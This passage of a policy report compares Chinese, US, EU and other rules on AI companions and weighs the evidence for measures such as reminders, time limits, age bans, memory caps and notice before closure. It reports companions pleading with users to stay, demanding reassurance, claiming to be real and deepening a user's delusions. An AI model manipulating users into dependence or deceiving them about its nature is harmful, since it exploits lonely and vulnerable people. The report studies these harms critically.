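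This is nearly the animators' sense of "digital human", so the draft would cover a rendered newsreader but probably not a text-only friend. A companion with an animated body, such as Ani, would fall under both sets of rules if a company offered it in China. Han Kun Law Offices (2026) explain in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that the Interim Measures deal with how an AI behaves towards people, while the draft deals with whose identity it takes on.

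The draft rules would require anyone who uses a person's sensitive information to create a digital virtual human to get that person's separate consent, and to delete the figure if the person withdraws consent. The woman who built an agent from recordings of her ex-boyfriend's voice would probably have needed his permission if the agent had also had a face. The rules also cover depictions of the dead and require a visible label throughout. Businesses that use a digital human would share duties with the company that supplies it. Mondaq reports proposed fines of up to 200,000 yuan.

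The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert still listed the draft as under consideration in July. The CAC doesn't appear to have issued a final version since then, so these remain proposals.

### New York, California and Washington

New York's law defines a companion by what the software can do. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong and Wang, 2026), a Chinese legal study that draws on American law, identifies three abilities: remembering the user, raising emotional subjects unprompted and keeping up a personal dialogue. The "thinking of you" messages described earlier would be good evidence of the second. Operators must tell users at the start, and again every three hours, that they are talking to an AI, and must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Asia Times.

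California's SB 243 covers chatbots that respond in a human-like way, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Like New York, California exempts customer-service bots. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm.

California's law requires every operator to publish a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts, including referrals to a crisis line, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they aren't talking to a human and should take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images for them or encouraging them to have sex. Unlike the rules in New York and China, California's law doesn't require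 regular reminders for adults.

Anyone injured by a breach of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Singer and Sheehan see this right to sue as the main difference from China. California leaves companies some freedom in how they prevent self-harm and makes them pay if they fail, whereas the CAC prescribes what they must do and supervises them directly. California's approach depends on users or their families recognising the harm and finding a lawyer, while China's depends on officials knowing which precautions work.

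Ordinary liability law also applies to companions. Han Kun report that in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the court was willing to treat the app as a product where her claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Other families can use that argument even in states with no law on companions. However, the ruling came early in the case, which settled before trial.

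Other states have since passed laws on disclosure and user safety, according to Duball in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. No federal law specifically covers AI companions. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, demanded information from seven companies about how they assess harm to children. A bipartisan Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would require companies to verify users' ages and keep minors off AI companions. That would go further than China's rules, which still allow a 15-year-old to use a human-like service that doesn't act as a partner or relative.

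### The European Union and Replika

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI companions to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. One disclosure at the first interaction is enough. Most people with an AI partner know what it is, so they will seldom learn anything from the disclosure. But it would have helped someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to visit a chatbot that had told him it was real.

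Since February 2025, Article 5 has also banned deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. A companion designed to hook its users breaks these rules only if the design also distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so Geopolitechs go too far in considering that such a companion would clearly break them. The case is much stronger if a companion persuades a lonely pensioner to spend her savings on virtual gifts than if it begs a user to stay and he talks for five more minutes, which does only slight harm.

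The Act imposes stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, such as many of those used in education. Consumer companions aren't automatically high-risk, though Han Kun note that some members of the European Parliament want them to be. The European Commission can extend the high-risk list, but only within areas the Act already names, so covering companions as a category may require new legislation.

The best-known European action against a companion company relied on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined Replika's maker €5 million. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data and had not properly checked their ages. The authority did not have to prove that Replika had made anyone dependent, which would have been much harder. But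 a company could correct both faults and still sell a companion that pleads with adults not to log off.

Britain and Australia regulate AI companions through online safety rules, which were not written to limit emotional attachment. In November 2024 the British regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share chatbots they have made with other users. At the time, a companion that talked only to its own user could fall outside most of the Act. Australia's industry codes, which have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026, require providers to keep sexual and self-harm material from children. Companies that break the codes can be fined up to A$49.5 million.

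### One app under three laws

Suppose an app has 120,000 monthly users, and Leo, who is 15 and has given his real age, asks it for a virtual girlfriend.

| Question | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the app provide her? | No, even if his parents agree | Yes, with limits on sexual content | Yes, unless it manipulates him or exploits his age harmfully |
| What must it tell him regularly? | How long he has been using it, every two hours | To take a break and that she is an AI, every three hours | Nothing after the first disclosure |
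| Does the number of users matter? | Yes, it triggers a security assessment | No | Not for these duties |

Leo can't have the virtual girlfriend in China, so the second row applies there only if he uses another human-like service. He could talk to a virtual study partner, and at 15 he wouldn't need his parents' consent under the Measures. It is less clear whether he could have a virtual best friend, because Article 14 forbids "virtual intimate relationships" and gives partners and relatives as examples. But a boy who tells a virtual friend everything may depend on it as much as another boy depends on a virtual girlfriend.

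In the EU, the age at which children can consent to an app processing their data varies by country. If a companion app relies on consent, a 15-year-old in Germany needs a parent's approval because Germany has kept the GDPR's standard age of 16. Italy has lowered the age to 14, so a 15-year-old there can consent without a parent.

Now suppose Leo claims to be 18. California's SB 243 gives him a minor's protections only if the company knows he is one, and it doesn't require the company to check. In China, a company that simply accepted his answer might not have taken the "effective measures" that Article 14 requires. If he passed a proper identity check with his father's card, the company would have a better defence, at least until he said something that suggested his real age, such as mentioning his ninth-grade homework. An Italian regulator would ask what checks the app had, as it did with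 Replika.

### Vague terms

The most common criticism of the Chinese rules is that their scope is unclear. The final text is narrower than the draft, but Dong and Wang still find the term "emotional interaction" too abstract. They would limit the rules to services whose main function or feature is to build or maintain a lasting emotional relationship. This would be clearer, but it could exempt ChatGPT, which is mainly a tool, even though members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had more partners on ChatGPT than on any companion app.

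Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to draft China's technical standards, proposed testing the software's behaviour instead. As Singer and Sheehan explain, a system would count as interacting emotionally if it met two of three conditions: it detects the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A customer-service bot that notices a customer is angry and apologises would meet the first two. The word "continuous" in the final Measures should still exclude it, because a customer seeking a refund does not want an ongoing exchange. But a coding assistant that remembers a programmer's bad week and asks about it could qualify.

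Officials and their advisers reply that technical standards will supply the detail. China took this approach with its rules on generative AI, which required models to uphold "Core Socialist Values". A standards committee explained several months later how to test for this. The same committee has called for proposals for a standard to accompany the Measures. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that regulators still had to work out detailed supervision and supporting standards, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), from *Economic Information Daily*.

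Four months later, Ma (2026) was still asking how to measure compliance with a ban on excessive flattery, in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接*, an article from *Legal Daily*. Ma argues that checking single replies misses the danger, which comes from the combined effect of a persona, memory and well-timed emotional responses over months. This fits the evidence in earlier sections, where "come home" was harmless in one conversation and terrible in another. It also means that a good test takes a lot of work, because it has to simulate months of conversation.

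The final Measures don't define "provider" either. If a small company builds a virtual boyfriend on Alibaba's model, it isn't clear whether the small company or Alibaba must prevent the chatbot from encouraging dependence. The draft's definition was too broad to settle this. Dong and Wang suggest that the company dealing with users should carry most of the duties, and that the model's supplier should answer for the app only if it knew or should have known about this use of its model. That seems fair, since the small company writes the persona and decides when the chatbot sends a message.

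### Monitoring users' feelings

A company has to monitor what people tell their AI companions in order to notice extreme emotion or dependence. Many users confide in an AI because nobody else is listening. If they learn that a remark about suicide may lead to a call to their parents, some will stop mentioning it, and the company will know less about the people in most danger. The call could also endanger a teenager whose father is the cause of the despair.

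Mistakes are also likely, as they are in OpenAI's search for attached users. Suppose that 60 of the example app's 120,000 users clearly intend to harm themselves in a given month. The software finds 80% of them, or 48, and wrongly flags 0.2% of everybody else:

0.002 × 119,940 ≈ 240 people.

The company would then make 288 calls, and five out of six would alarm a family for no reason. These figures are invented. Having an employee check each case before calling would prevent many of the mistakes, but the employee would have to read the conversation.

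The CAC seems to have taken some of this into account. The draft expressly required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence. The final text requires them only to act on what they discover, and makes protecting privacy a condition of looking for risks. It also reserves the call to the family for clear and serious danger. Zhang Jiyu, a legal scholar at Renmin University, told Xinhua that a companion could respond to lesser risks with supportive messages and alert contacts only in serious cases. These limits help, but a company can hardly discover that a user is dependent without looking for signs of dependence.

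Dong and Wang would go further and take users' mental health into account, because the Measures give special protection only to the young and the old. Under the Measures, the man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT deepened his delusions would get no more protection than any other adult. Dong and Wang propose a questionnaire before users can start intense role-play, much as a bank checks whether a customer understands a risky investment. They say this wouldn't exclude anyone, but their draft clause requires a contact person's consent before a user with a mental illness can have emotional companionship. An adult with depression would then need someone else's permission, and might well prefer to hide the diagnosis.

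### Small fines and weak checks

For an app with 120,000 monthly users, the largest fine in the Measures comes to

200,000 ÷ 120,000 ≈ 1.7 yuan per user,

or about 25 US cents. New York's penalties could reach the same total on the second day. In California, if 1,000 minors each proved an injury from one violation, the company would owe at least $1 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned manipulation. Asia Times describes the Chinese draft as threatening "substantial fines" and personal liability for executives, but its text contained neither.

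Regulators can also close a service, and app stores can remove it, which would cost a subscription business far more than the 200,000 yuan fine. Chinese data protection law, which applies alongside the Measures, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover. The withdrawal of agents from Doubao and Qwen suggests that large companies took the rules seriously.

Regulators also need to find out who is breaking the rules. When a *Beijing Daily* reporter tried several apps as the Measures took effect, EVE and MoMood required proof of identity, but Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye let new users start without it. The reporter then told a character on Maoxiang that he was 13. A warning appeared, but he could close it and carry on. An adult playing a schoolboy in a story might write the same thing. Some young users were discussing how to get in with a parent's identity card. Zhang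 Shule, an industry commentator, said identity checks make entry slower and harder but will not keep out every child.

Companies can also technically comply with the rules without changing much. Yao Rong, an education scholar at East China Normal University, told *People's Daily* that a pop-up and a mode for minors don't by themselves show that a company has done its duty, because the design may still encourage dependence. For example, a companion could remind a user of the time, then tell him a minute later how lonely it will be without him. Regulators could object to the second message under Article 8, but only if they knew about it. Users who dislike the limits may also turn to services abroad, which Latham & Watkins think the Measures probably don't cover.

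### Whose choice it is

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with the two American laws. It argues that the American laws largely let adults decide what kind of relationship to have with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, while the Chinese draft starts from the user's vulnerability and treats the relationship as a matter for society as well. If a woman prefers her AI partner to dating, the American approach treats this as her private choice, but under the Chinese approach it may be a sign of a social problem.

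Supporters of the Chinese rules answer that adults are still free to have AI partners. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, told Cui that the rules are guardrails rather than brakes. The text of the rules supports this, but the distinction may mean little to someone whose companion vanished from Qwen in July. A weakness of the American approach is that it relies on users' judgement, which Kirk and colleagues fear a companion can alter.

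## Proposed rules for networks that host AI agents, and tests of whether such measures work

Researchers and campaigners want to go beyond the reminders, breaks and age limits already in law. Some of the existing and proposed measures have good indirect evidence, from trials that varied one feature of a chatbot or from China's earlier limits on video games. Others are supported only by argument.

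### Labels on AI accounts

China's draft rules on digital virtual humans would require a label that stays visible throughout. A network could put a similar label on every AI agent in a feed or group chat. People who download a companion app know the companion is an AI, but someone scrolling through a feed may grow fond of an account they mistake for a person. A clear label could prevent that mistake.

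Labels are less promising against attachment in people who already know they are talking to a machine. Weibo users gave Comment Robert pet names even though its account openly identifies it as a machine. Namvarpour and Chang (2026) found in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* that teenagers felt guilt, obligation and grief towards companions they knew were artificial. An article in Tech Policy Press raises the same objection to US state disclosure laws.

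A label may still weaken the bond a little. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, who found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when it is labeled as AI. Feeling heard was also the main reason companions relieved loneliness in De Freitas's experiments, so a label that reduces attachment could reduce comfort too. A network could test labels by showing some users a small mark on the agent's profile and others a label beside every message, then asking both groups weeks later which accounts were AI and which they would miss.

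### Repeated reminders

New York already requires a reminder every three hours that a companion is not human. *The Rise of AI Companions* recommends that systems which encourage people to confide should also make clear that the chatbot has no feelings and cannot replace human care. The hope is that users who remember this will become less attached.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, argued in a February 2026 journal article that the evidence does not support this hope. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* gives their reasons. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are talking to a machine. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Confiding brings people closer, so a reminder might even strengthen the bond.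 Other users are sad that their companion isn't human, and a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone. The researchers warn that, in the worst case, it could encourage someone to think of dying to join the companion. They point to a young person whose final message expressed such a wish.

That message shows that the wish can exist, but not that a reminder would provoke it. Reminders may still be useful even if users already know the facts, just as drivers who know the speed limit still slow down when they pass a sign. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't oppose every reminder, and they accept that one may do less harm in a less emotional conversation. They want research on the wording and timing, according to Michigan State University (2026), Campos-Castillo's employer.

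Nobody appears to have published a trial of reminders with companion users. An app could run one with adults in California, since the law there doesn't require regular reminders for them. It would randomly assign new users to get no reminder after the first, one every three hours, or one every three hours except when they are distressed. Researchers would ask users about their loneliness that evening and about their attachment three months later.

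### Time limits

A time limit is stricter than a reminder to take a break because it ends the conversation whether or not the user wants to stop. The best evidence on time limits comes from video games in China. From November 2019, the government limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play a day, or three hours on public holidays. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9pm, and only on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and holidays.

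*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined playing records from 2.4 billion gamer profiles in the weeks around the first of two Chinese playtime rules. It defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on six days a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles played heavily before the rule and 0.88% after it. Heavy play rose by as much or more in several other countries, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase. Heavy play in China also rose after the stricter rule of 2021, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

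These figures cover accounts of all ages, but the rules applied only to minors. Zendle and colleagues had decided in advance that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would matter in practice, and an equally large fall would be a halving. If minors made up less than half of heavy players, the rules could have ended all heavy play by minors without producing a fall of that size. A child who cut back from two hours a day to one would not have affected the result, because neither amount counted as heavy play. The study is therefore much better evidence about gaming in general than about children.

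Studies that asked young people directly found less use. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. They reported playing for 60 minutes a day before the 2021 rule and 44 minutes after it, and Zhou and colleagues put compliance at 94%. But

44 × 7 = 308 minutes,

or about five hours a week, when the rule allowed three in an ordinary week. The children may have included offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, or some may have broken it.

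In *Restricting Video Games in China*, the economist Wang compared minors and adults aged 16 to 19 before and after the 2021 rule. The rule reduced minors' internet use by 56 minutes a day, but Wang found no measurable improvement in their study effort, grades or health, and their well-being fell slightly. Wang also cites reports that about a third of minors used a parent's account to get around the limit.

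A time limit on companions might likewise reduce use without making anyone healthier. It could also end a conversation with someone in crisis, although a company could allow exceptions. A trial could recruit adults who want to use their companion less and randomly assign them a daily limit they can't lift, a pop-up suggesting a break, or neither. The trial should measure their sleep, their time with friends and their use of other chatbots.

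The pop-up may be too easy to ignore. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tried six small obstacles, or "frictions", for chatbots that help with tasks, and its designers revised or dropped ideas that users could easily bypass. But the designers wanted to keep users thinking about their work, not to discourage chatbot use, so the study can't show whether a pause would help someone who relies on a companion for comfort.

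### Age checks and bans

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and later to less, and it introduced age checks, as Fortune (2025) reports. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* quotes Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for some of the bereaved families, as saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way.

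A ban protects teenagers only if they don't switch to a worse service. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, acknowledged that some might move to other services that allow open-ended chat, such as OpenAI's, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Others may borrow an adult's identity, as Chinese gamers did.

The ban may also have been dangerous for those who complied. An expert quoted in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* warned that they could be vulnerable in the weeks around it, because evidence links some suicidal behaviour to abrupt loss. Sewell Setzer's mother had taken away his phone as a punishment before he died, and she later saw his despondency as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. This risk is a good reason to end such relationships gradually and with support, but not to let more children start them.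 A company could turn away new users under 18 at once and give existing ones several months to leave.

No published study appears to show how the teenagers who lost access have fared. Researchers could use Wang's method to find out, comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after November 2025 and asking both groups about their mood, their friends and which other chatbots they had started using.

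### Memory limits, prompts and audits

Rules for companion apps don't cover people who become attached to a general assistant. In *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (2026), Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society makes recommendations about this gap in the laws. Shi and colleagues argue that people often start getting emotional support from chatbots by accident. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about a colleague and gets a sympathetic answer. The next time they are upset, they go back to the chatbot instead of calling a friend.

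Their main evidence is another result from the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. Participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Anything | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

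The researchers assigned topics at random, so the conversations probably caused the difference in preference. Despite this change, topic had no significant effect on how much people in the same trial socialised after a month.

Shi and colleagues want the law to cover general chatbots explicitly. Companies would have to warn new users that the chatbot may change whom they turn to for support, and notify them when a conversation shifts from a task to emotional support. They would also have to stop judging emotional conversations by time spent or return visits. Shi and colleagues have not tested any of these proposals. The notification has the same weakness as a reminder, since it would appear just as someone begins to open up.

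They also propose a cap on what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because memory makes it feel familiar. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives little support for this. Memory moved participants' view of the AI from tool towards friend by only 3 points, while warmth moved it by 14. However, the trial lasted four weeks, and memory may matter more after two years.

Long-term users value a chatbot's memory of past conversations. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the companion app Chai experimentally limited visible chat history to 14 days, users objected that they returned to old conversations to continue them. A chatbot without this memory also can't take into account that someone talked about suicide last week. Namvarpour and Chang propose letting users control the memory, which avoids both problems but relies on attached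 users to limit their own attachment. Over six months, an app could test a cap by giving some new users one week of memory and others unlimited memory.

Shi and colleagues also propose periodically prompting users to share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 Reddit posts, also suggests encouraging offline contact, along with stricter rules for romantic companions. A prompt to call a friend could be painful for someone who has none, and would be more useful if it included a way to meet someone. A university's chatbot, for example, could offer to pair a lonely student with another, as Li did in her trial. Nobody seems to have tested such prompts on companion users. A trial could compare the pairing offer with a general suggestion to call someone and with no prompt, and count how often people met.

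The last proposal is for independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. These audits could not separate cause from effect any better than the surveys can. Regulators would learn more by requiring large companies to randomly assign new features to users and publish the effects. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, call for long randomised trials of AI agents. A report for Virginia's legislature, JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), recommends adopting transparency rules that would build up evidence and reviewing each law's effects after it passes.

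Auditors can also test the model directly. The benchmark *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far a model reinforces a user's one-sided attachment over many turns. Its conversations are deliberately extreme, with a user who is cut off from other people and almost totally dependent on the chatbot. A model that fails is clearly dangerous, but passing does not rule out that a model encourages milder dependence in many more people.

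### Less warmth and less pleading

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that chatbots should stop pretending to be human. This proposal has the strongest evidence of them all, because Kirk's team randomised how warm and human-like a model was. Participants became less attached to colder versions but found them just as helpful (the difference was 0.2 points out of 100), so a developer could reduce warmth without making the product less useful.

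A developer can make an AI too cold. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–4% for the other versions. People who want affection may also leave for a warmer app, although the trial's participants grew to like the colder versions.

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Auri, an agent with some safeguards meant to limit attachment. Auri has a deliberately non-human design and presents itself as a companion rather than a romantic partner, and software checks for signs of over-dependence. However, Auri also starts conversations and posts updates about its own life. In a three-week study with 96 young adults, the team found that its system made Auri seem more natural and coherent, but this result doesn't show whether the safeguards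 limited attachment.

A narrower measure is to ban tactics that keep users talking. *SB 243*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an early version of the California bill of that name, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill became law. Experiments by De Freitas's team provide good evidence that such tactics work, since people stayed longer when companions pleaded with them as they said goodbye. It is unknown whether removing these tactics would make users less attached.

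A ban that covered only goodbyes would miss a lot of other companion behavior. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love. When another user's parents opposed a trip to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how precious it was to her.

A broad ban on apps pleading with users to stay would be hard to apply, because a language model's replies are always somewhat unpredictable and a lover in a story may plead for good dramatic reasons. Regulators could instead have a program say goodbye to an app a thousand times and limit how often the app may plead, so that they wouldn't have to judge single replies. To test whether this helps users, a company could remove the pleas for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare the two groups' sleep, attachment and cancellations after three months.

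### Notice and help when a companion closes

Gabriel and colleagues want developers to be clear about how long an agent will last, let users take their data elsewhere and accept a duty of care towards people who have invested emotionally. Companies seldom do much of this. Do and colleagues examined 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or closed a companion. The company gave no adequate warning in 20 cases and no practical help in 22. Such help could include a way to export conversations, a refund or access to the old version.

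For 19 of these events, the team used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. When the change came, the odds that a post expressed loneliness rose 49% more where the company had offered no help than where it had (plausible range 7% to 108%). If 5% of posts expressed loneliness after a change with help, about 7% would do so after a similar change without it. The gap then shrank quickly enough to close in about ten days.

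This evidence for practical help is encouraging, but companies that provide such help may differ in other ways from those that don't. For example, Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations, though Pi's users may have been less attached than Replika's. The forums also show only how people write, which may not match how they are doing.

Lack of warning made no detectable difference to the immediate reaction, though signs of depression increased more in the following days. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, found a clearer benefit from advance notice. People who knew beforehand that their AI companion would end felt less loss than those who lost it suddenly, especially if they had felt close to it. The experiment had only 26 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, notice is easy to give, and it gives people time to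 save what they can.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes planning a companion's ending from the start. One of its designs is a cloud-shaped companion that helps the user practise social skills to use with other people, and the user knows that its lifespan is limited. Many users would not choose a companion they are going to lose, and the design is only a prototype. A company closing an existing service could test a more modest version of the idea by offering a farewell conversation to a random half of its users.

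A bankrupt company may have no money for any of this. When funding for Moxie, a robot for children, collapsed, its maker still released OpenMoxie, which was meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. Regulators could require large companies to plan for a similar release while they are still solvent.

### What private-app rules miss in shared networks

Rules for private apps are designed for one person who has chosen an agent and whose identity the company knows. In a group chat, some members may not have chosen the agent, and the company may not know who they are. If Borges had added Liv to a group that included a 15-year-old, checking his age would not have protected the teenager. A two-hour timer makes little sense when eight people take turns writing. Members who dislike the agent can ignore it, but they can't get away from it without leaving the chat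 they share with their friends.

It is also unclear who is responsible for what the agent does. Companies have some responsibility for their own chatbots. In February 2024 a tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had offered by mistake. With Liv, Borges wrote the instructions, Anthropic supplied the model, and WhatsApp and Signal carried the messages. It would be reasonable to divide responsibility according to what each can control. The maker would be responsible for the persona and for what the agent stores, and the model's supplier for how the model responds to danger. The network would show who made the agent and remove it after serious complaints. WhatsApp and Signal couldn't do much more, because they encrypt messages and can't read them.

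Gabriel and colleagues suggest as a starting point that an agent should not do anything that would be illegal for its user to do. That would cover threats and fraud, but it would not stop an agent from telling every member of a group that it loves them, so networks would need their own rules on persona and private contact.

Requiring every member's consent before an agent joins would let one person block it for everyone, but under a majority vote, the others may have their messages stored against their will. Borges and Gill distinguish between an agent's presence and its use of people's messages. Following that distinction, the group could vote on whether the agent joins, while each member decides whether it may read and remember what they write. The agent would then miss parts of the conversation and sometimes give poor replies, but that seems an acceptable tradeoff. OpenAI protects members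 more simply by keeping ChatGPT's personal memory out of group chats.

Group moderators could let an agent speak only when someone addresses it, limit how many messages it sends, or remove it. But they can't see its private messages to members, where closer bonds may form. The network itself would have to stop agents from messaging members who haven't written to them first. The moderator may be the person who built the agent, as Borges was, so every member should be able to mute it. A network could test these powers by randomly giving each group that adds an agent either a version that waits to be addressed or one that joins in freely. It could compare how attached members become, how much they talk to one another, and how many leave.

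| Measure | What it is meant to change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on AI accounts | Mistaking an agent for a person | Indirect; knowing that it is AI doesn't prevent attachment |
| Repeated reminders | Losing sight of what the companion is | Arguments on both sides; no known trial with companion users |
| Time limits | Long hours of use | Mixed for gaming; fewer hours among minors in surveys, but no gain in health |
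| Bans for minors | Children's access to companions | No known study of outcomes; evasion is likely |
| Memory limits | Growing familiarity | One large trial, with little effect over four weeks |
| Prompts towards people | Replacement of human contact | No known trial with companion users |
| Independent audits | Harm that companies don't look for or report | Untested |
| Less warm design | Attachment to a human-like manner | Strong for attachment over four weeks; no effect on health found |
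| Bans on manipulative retention | Pressure to keep talking | Strong that the tactics prolong conversations; unknown for attachment |
| Notice before closure | The shock of sudden loss | One very small experiment; unclear in real closures |
| Export and other help at closure | Loss of the relationship's history | Moderate, from observation of 19 events |
| Consent and moderators' powers in groups | Contact that members didn't choose | Reasoning, and one case study of a single agent |
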